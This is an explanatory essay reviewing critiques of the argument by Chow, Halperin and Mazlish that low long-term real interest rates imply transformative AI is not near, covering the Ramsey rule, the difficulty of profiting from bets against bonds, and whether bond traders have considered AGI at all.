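# Critiques of Basil Halperin's claim that interest rates rule out near-term AGI

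## What the interest-rate argument claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can do. Forecasts of its arrival usually rest on trends in computing power or surveys of researchers. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using the price of long-term government debt instead. Their essay, *AGI and the EMH*, argues that people who expect to be extremely rich or dead in twenty years have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them much higher interest to attract money. Because long-term interest rates were low, the economists concluded that either AI with one of these effects is a long way off or financial markets are badly wrong about it. Critics have mostly answered that nobody can profit from correcting the price, that bond traders have never considered AGI, or that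 expecting AGI need not raise rates.

The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its benchmark is economic growth of about 30% a year if the AI is aligned (pursues goals that match human values) and human extinction if it is not.

### Real rates and efficient markets

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the loan is repaid, so the yield rises when the price falls. An ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so part of its yield only makes up for inflation. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. If a bond yields 5% and people expect prices to rise 3% a year, lenders expect to gain about 2% a year in purchasing power.

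Nobody observes expected inflation directly, and Chow and colleagues think that most research on real rates has suffered from poor estimates of it. They rely mainly on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The American version is called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities). Because TIPS compensate the holder for inflation, their yield measures the real rate directly. The measure is imperfect because TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds and their holders want some reward for risk.

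The argument relies on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) to get from a price to a forecast. The EMH claims that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. Anyone who knows that a bond is too expensive can gain by selling it, and the selling pushes the price down until the gain is gone. The price may still be wrong, but no one knows in which direction. Halperin and his coauthors illustrate this with an example from the economist Armen Alchian. After hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Lithium was the secret ingredient. But some people already knew that, whereas no one yet knows what the economy of 2050 will be like. Halperin and his coauthors list tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

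### The Ramsey rule

The link between interest rates and the future is a standard equation in macroeconomics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is expected growth over the same period. The term ρ (rho) stands for impatience, which includes both the preference for having things now and the risk of not being alive later. The term σ (sigma) measures consumption smoothing, the preference for spending evenly over time. Someone with a high σ who expects a large pay rise next year wants to spend some of it now, so they save less or borrow. When everyone expects to be richer, everyone wants to do this at once, so savings become scarce and the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

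Halperin and his coauthors give an example in which ρ is 1% and σ is 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%, and growth of 30% gives 1% + 30% = 31%. The real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. Economists disagree about σ, but their estimates usually lie between 0.5 and 5, and even at 0.5, growth of 30% gives a real rate of 16%.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that humanity will be gone next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, borrowing $10 today costs $5 in expectation, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay it. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the borrower owes $20 if humanity survives, or $10 in expectation. A market full of such people would have a very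 high interest rate. No one has good data on how rates respond to the risk of extinction, so the evidence comes from how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the mechanism, but they don't show that such changes in behavior would move a national interest rate.

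Good and bad outcomes would both raise the interest rate, which is the main reason Chow, Halperin and Mazlish prefer interest rates to share prices. In an appendix, they say that extinction would make shares worthless, so hopes and fears about AI cancel out in a stock index. Even if all goes well, a government might seize the profits, or they might go to a company with no publicly traded shares. Faster growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, which can lower share prices on balance. One commenter replied that semiconductor shares, measured against the rest of the market, avoid many of these problems, and noted that Nvidia had risen about 161% in under a year. But a chipmaker can do very well from AI that never transforms the economy. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) study bonds for a related reason. A share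 price can move because expected profits change or because investors value future money differently, while the price of a safe bond changes only for the second reason.

### The 2023 model

The jump from 3% to 31% assumes that everyone is certain of what is coming. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues built a small model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. They took the probabilities from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI from the growth of computing power: 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. The economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is misaligned and humanity dies out, a figure they took from the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. Otherwise, growth jumps to 30% a year.

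With these inputs the 30-year real rate comes out at 5.9%. With no prospect of transformative AI it is 2.8%. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so the model runs too high even without AI, a known fault of such simple models. The authors therefore put their weight on the gap of about three points between the two results. The gap depends heavily on the timeline:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
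|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timeline) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The increase is only three points, compared with 28 in the worked example, because a 30-year bond is worth owning mainly for futures in which its holder is alive and not fabulously rich. After extinction the repayment is useless, and in a world of explosive growth an extra thousand dollars hardly matters. A buyer today therefore pays almost entirely for the futures in which transformative AI has not come, so the extra interest ends up close to the yearly chance that it comes. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, and the model adds 13.0 points. A 50% chance within ten years is a little under 7% a year, and the model adds 6.5 points. For the same reason, raising the odds of misalignment from 0 to 100% moves the predicted rate only from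 5.8% to 6.3%.

The argument is strongest against the forecasts in the bottom rows of the table. Someone who gave even odds of AGI by 2032 had to explain why rates were not several points higher. The argument is weaker against the forecasts in the top rows. The 30-year real rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, which Halperin and his coauthors attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A rise of half a point or one point because of AI could not be distinguished from the effects of such causes. A one-in-five chance of AGI by 2043 was therefore quite compatible with the bond market of the time.

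### Long timelines or mispriced markets

Halperin and his co-authors concluded that either markets are right and transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are underestimating it and real rates are too low. They leaned towards the first, writing that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years. Asked whether readers should revise their own forecasts, they answered "Probably!" But they also called the argument only one of several models to consider, and told readers who disagreed with the market to bet on rising rates or to borrow while borrowing was cheap. Saying that interest rates "rule out" near-term AGI leaves out the possibility that markets are wrong.

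*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) claims that a one-year real rate of 1.2% is "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. This misapplies the Ramsey rule, because a one-year rate reflects expected growth over one year and carries almost no information about 2043. The relevant rate is the 30-year rate, which was 1.6% in May 2023.

### The later paper

The essay's evidence that rates follow growth consisted of scatter plots. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years, and in the first two countries over fifteen and twenty years as well. The data began in 1985 at the earliest, and the periods overlapped heavily. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) sought stronger evidence in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They collected professional forecasters' ten-year expectations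 of growth and inflation in 89 countries, along with yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and corrected for the risk of government default. They then tested whether real rates rise when forecasters become more optimistic about growth.

Real interest rates do rise with expected growth, but modestly. On average, the real rate was about half a percentage point higher for each extra point of expected growth. Changes in growth expectations explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, and Halperin and his coauthors acknowledge that many other factors matter. At half a point per point, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would still raise real rates by about 15 points. But that extrapolates far beyond the data, because they reduced noise by excluding cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between one survey and the next.

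The 2023 draft did not yet include the evidence of causation from patent announcements that it promised. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, a retitled version from December 2024, states in its abstract that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 version's finding more cautiously, as a cross-country correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth. They contrast it with earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation and found a weak or negative relationship. The horizon matters because a central bank that raises rates to fight inflation slows the economy, so high rates and low growth occur together for a few years.

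### What counts as AGI

The argument concerns only growth of 30% a year or the end of humanity, and AGI need not bring either. A machine could match people at most intellectual work and still leave growth at 4% or 5%, if the tasks it cannot do hold back the rest of the economy. Chow and colleagues mention such bottlenecks. They also report a survey of European economists in which 64% expected AI to raise world growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, and many of them added that the increase would probably be smaller. The paper's definitions also exclude an AI that took power from people without killing them.

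Halperin largely accepts this. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), he said that growth of 10% or more would certainly push rates up a lot, but that 5% growth would be hard to read from them. Under the Ramsey rule, going from 2% to 5% growth adds three points to the real rate if σ is 1, and 1.5 points at the strength the authors found in their data. By Halperin's own estimate, long-term rates had already risen by more than that, about 3.5 points, since the depths of the pandemic, probably for other reasons. He did use the words "ruling out" in the interview, but only for the most extreme scenario over a short horizon, and he thought a boom like that of the late 1990s entirely plausible. The objection therefore succeeds against the popular claim about AGI, but not against the authors' claim, which anyone who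 expects explosive growth within a decade still has to answer.

### Real rates since 2022

Rates have risen since the essay appeared. The 30-year real rate rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.6% at the end of 2022. Halperin put it at 2.75% on the day of the interview, the highest in 20 or 25 years. Monthly averages in the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) are slightly lower, at 2.62% for March and 2.66% for April. *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), a page that tracks Treasury data, gives 2.72% for 11 June.

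It has probably climbed further. The ten-year real rate rose from 2.04% in May to 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). On 24 September the ordinary 30-year yield, which includes expected inflation, reached its highest level since 2004. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, attributed this to renewed fear of inflation and strong economic data. But Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February came from a rise in the real rate. Fear of inflation should not affect the real rate directly, though it can do so indirectly if investors expect the central bank to respond.

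In March, Halperin said that monetary policy and the fight against inflation "probably" explained most of the rise in rates. He added that AI companies were probably also pushing rates up by borrowing heavily to build data centres. Their demand for money today can raise rates even if no lender expects explosive growth. Other economists are less sure of the cause. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that the natural rate (the short-term real rate that would hold once temporary disturbances had passed) has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which they call a puzzle. In their study, news about government budgets explains perhaps a fifth of the rise, and news about AI or monetary policy explains none of it.

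Between the end of 2022 and June 2026, the 30-year real interest rate rose by 1.1 percentage points, exactly the increase that the paper's model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But we can't tell from the rate alone whether investors have raised their estimate from zero to 20% or have not thought about AI at all. The rate has not risen by 6.5 points, which would have been much harder to explain by causes other than AI.

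## Whether anyone can profit from betting on AGI

Low interest rates are evidence against near-term AGI only if well-informed traders would have pushed them up had AGI been near. Several critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that widespread belief in transformative AI would raise rates, but argue that the few people who see it coming can't profit from it. If they are right, rates could stay low until shortly before AGI arrives.

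### Betting on extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, made this argument in comments under the 2023 essay. He wrote that an informed trader acts early, hoping to profit once everyone else agrees. For instance, someone who works out that a new drug is effective can buy the maker's shares and sell them for more after the company publishes its trial results. This strategy requires some public event to settle the matter. Yudkowsky's own example is a prediction market on whether potassium makes people lose weight. Nobody can observe that directly, so people can only bet on what a particular experiment or judge will report.

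If AI kills everyone, traders who predicted it can't collect on their bets afterward. Yudkowsky imagines an infallible informant who tells a bond trader that everyone will die in 2030. The trader should stop saving for retirement, but betting against bonds over the next two years makes money only if other traders also come to expect the end and sell. They have little reason to, because they would lose their jobs if they bet on extinction and were wrong, and die if they were right. The informed trader can foresee this and doesn't make the bet either. Yudkowsky expects that even a week before the end, the best-informed traders would go on holiday with their families instead of selling bonds.

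Yudkowsky argues that bond prices reflect only what traders think other people will believe in a few years. Rates could therefore be low whether AGI was a century away or was about to kill everyone before most investors believed in it. He thinks an asteroid would distort prices less, because people could agree that it was coming. The main obstacle to an informed trader profiting is therefore that others stay unconvinced until the end. He adds that even a profitable insight may not move a large market. Some traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes, but they had too little money to shift real interest rates.

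### Betting on abundance

The same problem may arise if AI goes well, as Jakob (2023) argued in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*. He imagines a machine that will pay out $100, plus interest for the delay, at an unknown date. A patient investor would pay $99 for it today. But if the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives, its owner will by then be either dead or too rich to care about $100. Nobody would buy it the day before it paid out, or the day before that, and so on back to the present, so it is worth nothing today.

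An informed investor would do better to spend more and take longer holidays, but doing so hardly affects the interest rate. Jakob estimates the world's assets at $500 trillion or more, and yearly saving at between a quarter and a third of world income. Roughly tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. He concludes that interest rates are closer to a poll of the upper middle class in America and Europe than to a poll of the best-informed investors.

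The argument that abundance would make winnings worthless is less convincing than the argument about extinction, because abundance need not arrive overnight. If consumption smoothing has a strength of 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. After one year of 30% growth, an extra dollar is still worth 77% as much as before, and after five years, 27%. Someone who bet on rising rates could collect early in the boom, when everyone could see the growth and the winnings were still valuable.

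Caleb Maresca made a related objection under Jakob's post. Even very rich people may want to be richer than their neighbours, for prestige or political power. If traders know that the public will start saving less on a certain day, some will bet on higher rates the day before, others will bet earlier to get ahead of them, and the rise in rates will move towards the present. Jakob replied that these claims conflict, because if money keeps its value after transformative AI, people have no reason to stop saving. But if growth is very fast rather than instantaneous, money could lose, say, a quarter of its value to its owner each year, which would discourage saving but still leave traders a reason to bet. Jakob's reply works only if people become rich suddenly, and he himself calls the assumption that money will be nearly worthless unrealistic.

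### Selling bonds and never repaying

Halperin and colleagues recommend shorting government bonds. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys an identical one to give back. If interest rates have risen in the meantime, the bond has become cheaper and the seller keeps the difference. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he made such a bet against 30-year government bonds.

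Halperin and his coauthors mainly reply that a short seller can profit before AGI arrives, as soon as enough other investors change their minds. Every bet against a wrong price depends on other investors eventually changing their minds. An argument that nobody should count on this would rule out all such bets, so critics have to explain why AGI is different. Joel Becker, commenting on Jakob's post, added that anyone who believes in near-term AGI should expect other people to notice it too, and could even place the bet first and then try to convince them.

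A reply under the essay by Halperin and colleagues argues that a correct bet can pay off even if other investors never change their minds, and compares it to buying an undervalued share. Suppose Google is going to pay a dividend of $1 trillion in 2030 and investors don't know. Someone who buys the shares now profits if other investors find out before 2030, because the price goes up. If nobody finds out, the buyer still receives the dividend. Now suppose the world is going to end in 2030. If investors find out in time, bond prices fall and the short seller profits. If they don't, the short seller still has the money from selling the bond in 2023, which is in effect a low-interest loan that never has to be repaid.

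The comparison fails because Google's shareholder receives cash to spend, while a short seller usually has to leave the proceeds with the broker as security. One commenter pointed out that a lender would demand a lot of collateral for such a long loan, and might close the position at a loss if rates fell before rising. Another said that nobody will lend a large sum for 15 years or more without security, because most people who would borrow on those terms would default. Student loans come closest, but they pay for an education rather than for extra spending before the world ends.

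Mortgages are a partial exception. *On AI and interest rates*, a January 2023 reply to the essay, describes a 30-year mortgage that its author took out in 2021 at a fixed 2.5%. The author had since made more from the mortgage than from all other income combined, but AI was only a minor motive for taking it out, because the loan was a bargain anyway. A mortgage has to pay for a house, though it leaves the buyer's other savings free to spend. Halperin and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect AGI soon could borrow to fund AI safety work now. Yudkowsky would wait until AGI was more obviously close, lenders were offering long-term loans, and there was something useful to spend the money on.

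Large institutions wouldn't need a loan, since they could sell the bonds they already own and spend the money. But commenters on the essay doubted that any would. Hedge funds buy long-term bonds to resell them within a year or so, and care little about repayment in 2050. Pension funds do need the repayments, but a manager who sold the bonds because they expected no pensioners to be alive to collect would gain nothing personally and might be breaking the law.

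People who expect AGI to cause human extinction soon can benefit from saving less and borrowing what they can. This supports the advice Halperin and his coauthors give to individuals, but not their inference from bond prices that AGI isn't near. A trader who bets against an ordinary mispricing can reinvest the winnings and attract other people's money until the bets are large enough to move the price. Someone who only spends their savings sooner can't build up larger bets in this way.

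### What the bet would earn

Halperin and colleagues estimate that if real rates ought to be three percentage points higher, investors could gain about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. The estimate uses a bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Privately held Treasury bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of four years, so a rise of three points would cut their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for a little over half of that loss.

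For small investors, the essay suggests shorting LTPZ, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years, which should lose 60% if rates rise three points. That figure is an approximation, as the essay acknowledges, because bond prices fall more slowly as yields climb. A bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose about 44% if its yield went from 1.6% to 4.6%. The alternative is to buy a fund that does the shorting, such as TTT, which makes a triple-leveraged bet against ordinary Treasury bonds with a duration of 18 years. If rates rose three points, it would gain 3 × 18 × 3 = 162%. But TTT bets on nominal rates, which include expected inflation. If AI made goods much cheaper, expected inflation could fall while real rates rose, and nominal rates might not move.

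One commenter tried to work out what TTT would earn for someone who saw a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. In that case the investor would gain the 162%. Otherwise they would lose 80%, slightly less than the fund had lost over the previous decade. The commenter arrived at a return of about 5% a year, but forgot to weight the two outcomes by their probabilities. The correct sum for each dollar invested is

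0.5 × 2.62 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.41

The bet had an expected gain of 41% over ten years, or about 3.5% a year. The 30-year Treasury bonds being bet against also yielded about 3.5% at the time, so the bet was expected to earn no more than the bonds. To match shares that return 8% a year, the investor would have needed to be about 81% sure of AGI within the decade.

Costs make this worse. TTT charges about 1% a year, and paying that for ten years on the winning side would lower the expected return to about 2.5%. Shorting LTPZ avoids fund charges, but one commenter put the fee for borrowing its shares at 7% a year. The essay's approximation implies that the 1.1-point rise in real rates up to June 2026 would have earned an LTPZ short seller about 22%. Borrowing the shares would have cost about 24% over the same period if the fee had stayed at 7%.

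The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out a further problem in a comment under the essay by Halperin and colleagues. TTT resets its bet every day, so its return depends on the path rates take as well as where they end up. Suppose bond prices rise 10% one day and return to their old level the next. A fund that is short three times over loses 30% and then gains 27% on what is left, which leaves it down 11%. Between January 2019 and January 2023, the 20-year Treasury yield rose by about one point. The essay's method predicts a 54% gain for TTT over that period, but the fund lost about 20%. When rates rise steadily, the daily reset increases the fund's gain instead. In 2022, TTT gained 150%, far more than three times the 31% that an ordinary fund of long-term Treasury bonds lost.

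The calculation of 3.5% a year also assumes that the investor has to wait ten years. The whole 162% gain could come in a single year, since duration measures how sensitive a price is to interest rates, not how long a gain takes to arrive. If the chance of this is still 50%, and the fund otherwise loses 15% in the year (a rate that compounds to a loss of about 80% over ten years), the expected gain is about 74% in one year.

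Halperin and colleagues also objected that their critics looked at total return instead of return relative to risk. They argued that someone who is certain the market is wrong runs little risk, and so can bet more heavily than they could on shares. Wei Dai correctly replied that even an investor who knows where rates will end up can lose money on the way there, and that Halperin and colleagues hadn't calculated a return relative to risk themselves. Recessions add to the danger because they tend to push yields down. One commenter estimated that a short seller could lose 20% to 40% in a recession, while other investments were also falling.

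Most people who wanted to bet on AGI bet on something other than interest rates. The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to Jakob, said that many investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were buying shares in AI companies because the returns were better. Readers who later checked the share tips in *How to hopefully ethically make money off of AGI*, a post of investment advice, found that the tips had easily beaten the S&P 500 index of large American companies, though one reader warned that this might only reflect greater risk. So people can profit from expecting AGI, but buying shares does little to correct the price of bonds.

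### How much warning investors would get

Halperin and colleagues concede that shorting bonds could fail if AI killed everyone overnight. They argue that refusing the bet for this reason requires believing both that there will be a fast takeoff (a jump from ordinary to overwhelming AI that leaves markets no time to react) and that investors won't see it coming. Yudkowsky believes both, but denied that the second required "a lot of" scepticism about markets. Another commenter thought it more likely that AI would speed up growth and cause smaller disasters, such as terrorism or war, before any sudden takeoff. Rates would then rise early enough for traders to profit.

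Jakob's argument doesn't depend on an overnight takeoff. In the discussion under the essay, he suggested that AGI might be ten years away and that the world might not realise it until one to three years beforehand. Until then, betting on higher rates wouldn't make sense for most people. The strength of this objection depends on how much an investor loses while waiting. If TTT loses 15% a year while rates stand still, an investor who waits two years for the 162% gain ends up 90% ahead. After six years, the gain only makes up for the losses. After eight years, even an investor who was right about AGI ends up with only 72% of the original stake.

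Waiting costs professional investors less. According to commenters' figures, a large investor would pay about 3.5% a year in yield on the bonds and earn about 2.9% on cash, for a net cost of about 0.6 points a year. A fund could hold the position for decades if its clients would tolerate it. Few would, and a manager whose clients leave after three bad years can't act on something that other investors will take eight years to recognise.

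The dispute therefore depends on how long before AGI most investors would see it coming. If they would see it five or ten years ahead, traders have good reason to bet on it before others do, and low long-term rates are evidence against AGI in the next decade. If they would see it only a year or two ahead, low rates are evidence against AGI in the next few years and not much beyond that. Jakob accepts the short-range version. He expects markets to be in turmoil during the last year before AGI, so he counts calm markets as some evidence that AGI is more than a year away.

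## Whether bond markets have considered AGI at all

Some critics believe that in January 2023 almost nobody in the bond market had considered AGI. Even a profitable bet moves interest rates only if traders think of making it. On this account, low rates did not reflect a judgment that AGI was unlikely, and they would have been just as low whether AGI was five years away or a century away.

### What bond traders think about

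In the top comment under the essay by Halperin and colleagues, also posted on LessWrong, a reader named Jim argued that a market price only combines what traders have thought. Share prices are good at predicting which companies will succeed because many people study those companies' products, markets and managers, and the people who do it well get more money to trade with. For bond prices to reject early AGI in the same way, traders who control a lot of money would need to have estimated its probability. Jim was sure they hadn't. He said trading firms' internal messages would contain nothing about AI timelines and interest rates, and the occasional trader who had thought about it could bet everything without noticeably affecting prices.

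Jim was guessing about the messages, but a commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund confirmed that nobody in those markets talked about AI causing a massive increase in growth. The trader added that yields probably wouldn't move even if people accepted the idea. Rates traders rarely look more than one or two years ahead, even to events with a known date, such as the Y2K computer bug or a contentious Italian election. A war, a pandemic or a terrorist attack could make a ten-year bet on growth lose money even if the prediction about AI was correct.

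The trader also expected the Federal Reserve to counteract such a bet. If speculators pushed up long-term rates because they expected a boom in ten years, borrowing would become more expensive now and the economy would suffer. The Fed would then cut its overnight rate and, if necessary, buy bonds until long-term rates came down again. Since it can buy as many bonds as it likes, the speculators would lose. This is a good reason for a small group not to make the bet, but it is a weaker argument if the whole public expects to be much richer and starts spending more, because holding rates down would then cause inflation, which the Fed also has to prevent.

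Another commenter had asked friends in finance whether 30-year bonds revealed anything about AI or extinction, and concluded that they didn't. The typical buyer of a 30-year bond hopes to sell it at a profit in five or ten years, when rates are lower. Banks and other institutions buy government bonds because regulators require it. The commenter still thought that investors clearly didn't expect the economy to double or vanish within five to ten years. So this criticism doesn't undermine the most important part of the interest-rate argument, which was always strongest against very short timelines.

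Halperin agreed in a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, that markets do worse over long periods. Four years before an American presidential election, for instance, the odds on prediction markets are far too high for people who will never win, because betting against them ties up money for four years. But he also said that investors have to think far ahead to price shares at all, because the average payment to a shareholder is at least ten or twenty years away.

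The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Jim's comment "slightly too strong". In *On AI and interest rates*, he wrote that a few traders, himself included, had rearranged their investments because of AI, but that this had barely affected prices. Many traders at Jane Street, a large trading firm, knew the arguments, but nearly all of their trades ended too soon for AI to matter. A commenter on the essay added that anyone there who wanted to make a multi-year bet on interest rates would have to leave and find someone to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

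Mowshowitz took low rates as evidence that people didn't yet agree that AI would have a large economic effect. He denied that investors had studied the effect and judged it tiny. He predicted that even at the end of 2024, prices would reflect too little of AI's impact, and that investors would be slow to react at every step.

One reply to Jim was that it hardly matters whether traders think AGI is unlikely or have never thought about it. If AGI is near, they are missing a chance to profit either way, and investors have a strong incentive to look for possibilities that others ignore. This reply is fair when spotting such a possibility is profitable, but it is weaker here because a trader who sees AGI coming may still have no good way to profit before it arrives.

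### How a minority view gets into prices

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that interest rates only confirmed what everyone already knew, that most people, including most of the rich and influential, didn't expect AGI within 30 years. Anyone who knew they held a minority view had no reason to change it on learning that bond prices reflected the majority view. Shah was comfortable disagreeing with the majority because people who worked on AGI had thought about it for much longer than everyone else.

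Halperin and colleagues objected strongly, arguing that the people who know most have the most to gain from trading, so they determine the market price even if most people are uninformed. They pointed to lithium shares, which soared in 1954 although most people knew nothing about bomb design.

Shah asked Halperin and his co-authors to describe a world in which nearly all hedge-fund managers, bankers and billionaires dismissed AGI within 30 years, yet market prices implied that it was coming. He couldn't see how such prices would last, because the sceptics would have most of the money and would trade against anyone who disagreed until prices returned to where they started.

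Carl Shulman estimated that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly probably controlled less than $1 trillion. Even $1 trillion would buy only a small part of the world's chip, cloud and AI companies, and their other shareholders would gladly sell as prices rose. Believers mostly bought these shares instead of betting on interest rates, so any effect of their beliefs would appear in share prices first. Shulman also noted that financial analysts almost never discussed AGI, and that the few who mentioned it usually said they would leave it out of their forecasts.

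Halperin and colleagues answered that prices can change without much trading. If everyone learns that a mine has flooded, the owner's shares fall at once, because nobody will pay the old price. Shulman agreed, but said this works only when nobody disagrees about the news. His counterexample was the aftermath of the 2020 presidential election, when the odds on prediction markets implied a real chance that Donald Trump would overturn the result. Well-informed bettors made large profits, some in the millions, but partisan bettors kept the odds wrong. The economists objected that such markets limit the size of bets and are tiny compared with government debt. Shulman replied that the odds had also been wrong in cryptocurrency markets without limits.

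Shulman's argument is stronger. The size of the government bond market makes careless mistakes less likely, but it also makes a small minority's opinion harder to detect. The lithium producers were small companies by comparison, and few of their shareholders would have had a firm opinion about bomb design that gave them a reason to sell.

The economists also named two large investors who already took AGI seriously. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, expected it within 6 to 12 years and said it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. Jim was wrong if he meant that no large investor had heard of the idea. But Wood and Son both invested in technology companies, as Shulman would have predicted, which left people who weren't thinking about AGI to set bond prices.

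### Lithium, Challenger and COVID

Alchian described the lithium case in a paper for his colleagues at the RAND Corporation. RAND's leaders suppressed it, apparently because they knew he was right. Halperin and colleagues offered a second case, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, after which investors seem to have identified the supplier at fault before any definitive information was public.

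The bomb's ingredients and the cause of the explosion were both existing facts that people could discover, and for the explosion, investors had only a handful of companies to choose from. There is less knowledge of this kind about AI. Employees of AI companies know how good their unreleased models are, which might help them forecast the next year or so, but hardly the next thirty. The two stories are also famous because investors got them right, and people don't tell stories about accidents after which investors blamed the wrong firm.

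Critics prefer the example of COVID-19. On 26 January 2020, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that readers should worry about the new coronavirus. By 6 February, according to a commenter under the essay, one household was already discussing what they would run out of if they couldn't go out for weeks. Share prices began to crash on 20 February, 25 days after the forum post. Mowshowitz also cites the date of the crash as a reason to doubt that investors had examined and dismissed AI.

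Others think the investors behaved sensibly. One commenter at first thought they had reacted late, but then found a daily record of confirmed cases. In it, 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading abroad. The forum's worries were unusual even among people who liked to forecast. In a mid-January prediction tournament, only one participant thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill 10,000 people. Newspapers and the general public caught up around 12 March, three weeks after the crash began.

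This defence is incomplete, because a price is supposed to reflect a risk before anyone confirms it. If investors in early February had seen a one-in-four chance of a pandemic that would knock a third off share prices, shares should have fallen by about 8% straight away. But the right price is hard to know. Someone who bought the S&P 500 on 20 February and held it was 20% ahead by January 2023.

Yudkowsky also argued that people who saw the pandemic coming could safely predict that share prices would become more volatile, and that some made fortunes that way. But he knew of nobody who had predicted the whole sequence of a crash, an even steeper recovery after the Fed stepped in, and then high inflation. He thinks forecasting how interest rates would respond to AGI is at least as hard.

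COVID therefore shows that investors can overlook an important risk for a few weeks, until the evidence is plain. For the inattention objection to hold, they must overlook AGI for years, while companies release better models every few months and newspapers write about them constantly. Investors could do this if they notice AI but think of it as an ordinary technology, though that would be a different kind of mistake from missing the early news about COVID.

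Investors have misjudged technologies before. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, after a boom in internet companies. Inattention can't explain that error, since investors had been following those companies closely. A more relevant case is Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that its shares had risen by about 1,000% since the essay appeared. He and his coauthors were therefore using market prices as evidence about AI when investors were badly underestimating demand for the chips it runs on. Investors might still have been right about AGI, since chip sales can grow without it.

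### Attention since 2023

In 2023, Halperin and colleagues replied to Jim that many participants in financial markets were thinking about these issues. But Halperin later told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that "very few people" in finance had been thinking about AGI two or three years earlier. He believed the idea was now spreading quickly through Wall Street, although he hadn't seen a definitive survey. He added that market prices had been especially useful before ChatGPT, when so few people were trying to forecast AGI. That would be true if the few traders who had thought about AGI controlled enough money to set bond prices, but Shulman denies that they did.

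Halperin's main example of the change was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with him had inspired the essay. Aschenbrenner had since started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, which by then managed a reported $1.5 billion, less than a ten-thousandth of the $17 trillion of Treasury bonds in private hands when the essay appeared. He expects interest rates to rise as bond traders start to take AGI into account. Banks and consultancies had, on average, hardly changed their ten-year growth forecasts.

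Bond investors now discuss how AI will affect interest rates. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, reports that a growing share of central bankers expect AI to push rates up in the long run, and finds little empirical support for their view. A Reuters column describes a related argument over whether AI will let the Fed cut rates; the head of research at the investment firm Carlyle doubts that it will. The hedge-fund trader's remark that nobody talks about AI and growth is therefore out of date. But these discussions concern a rise in productivity, perhaps like that of the late 1990s, and don't show that bond investors have estimated the probability of explosive growth or human extinction.

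### Bond yields around model releases

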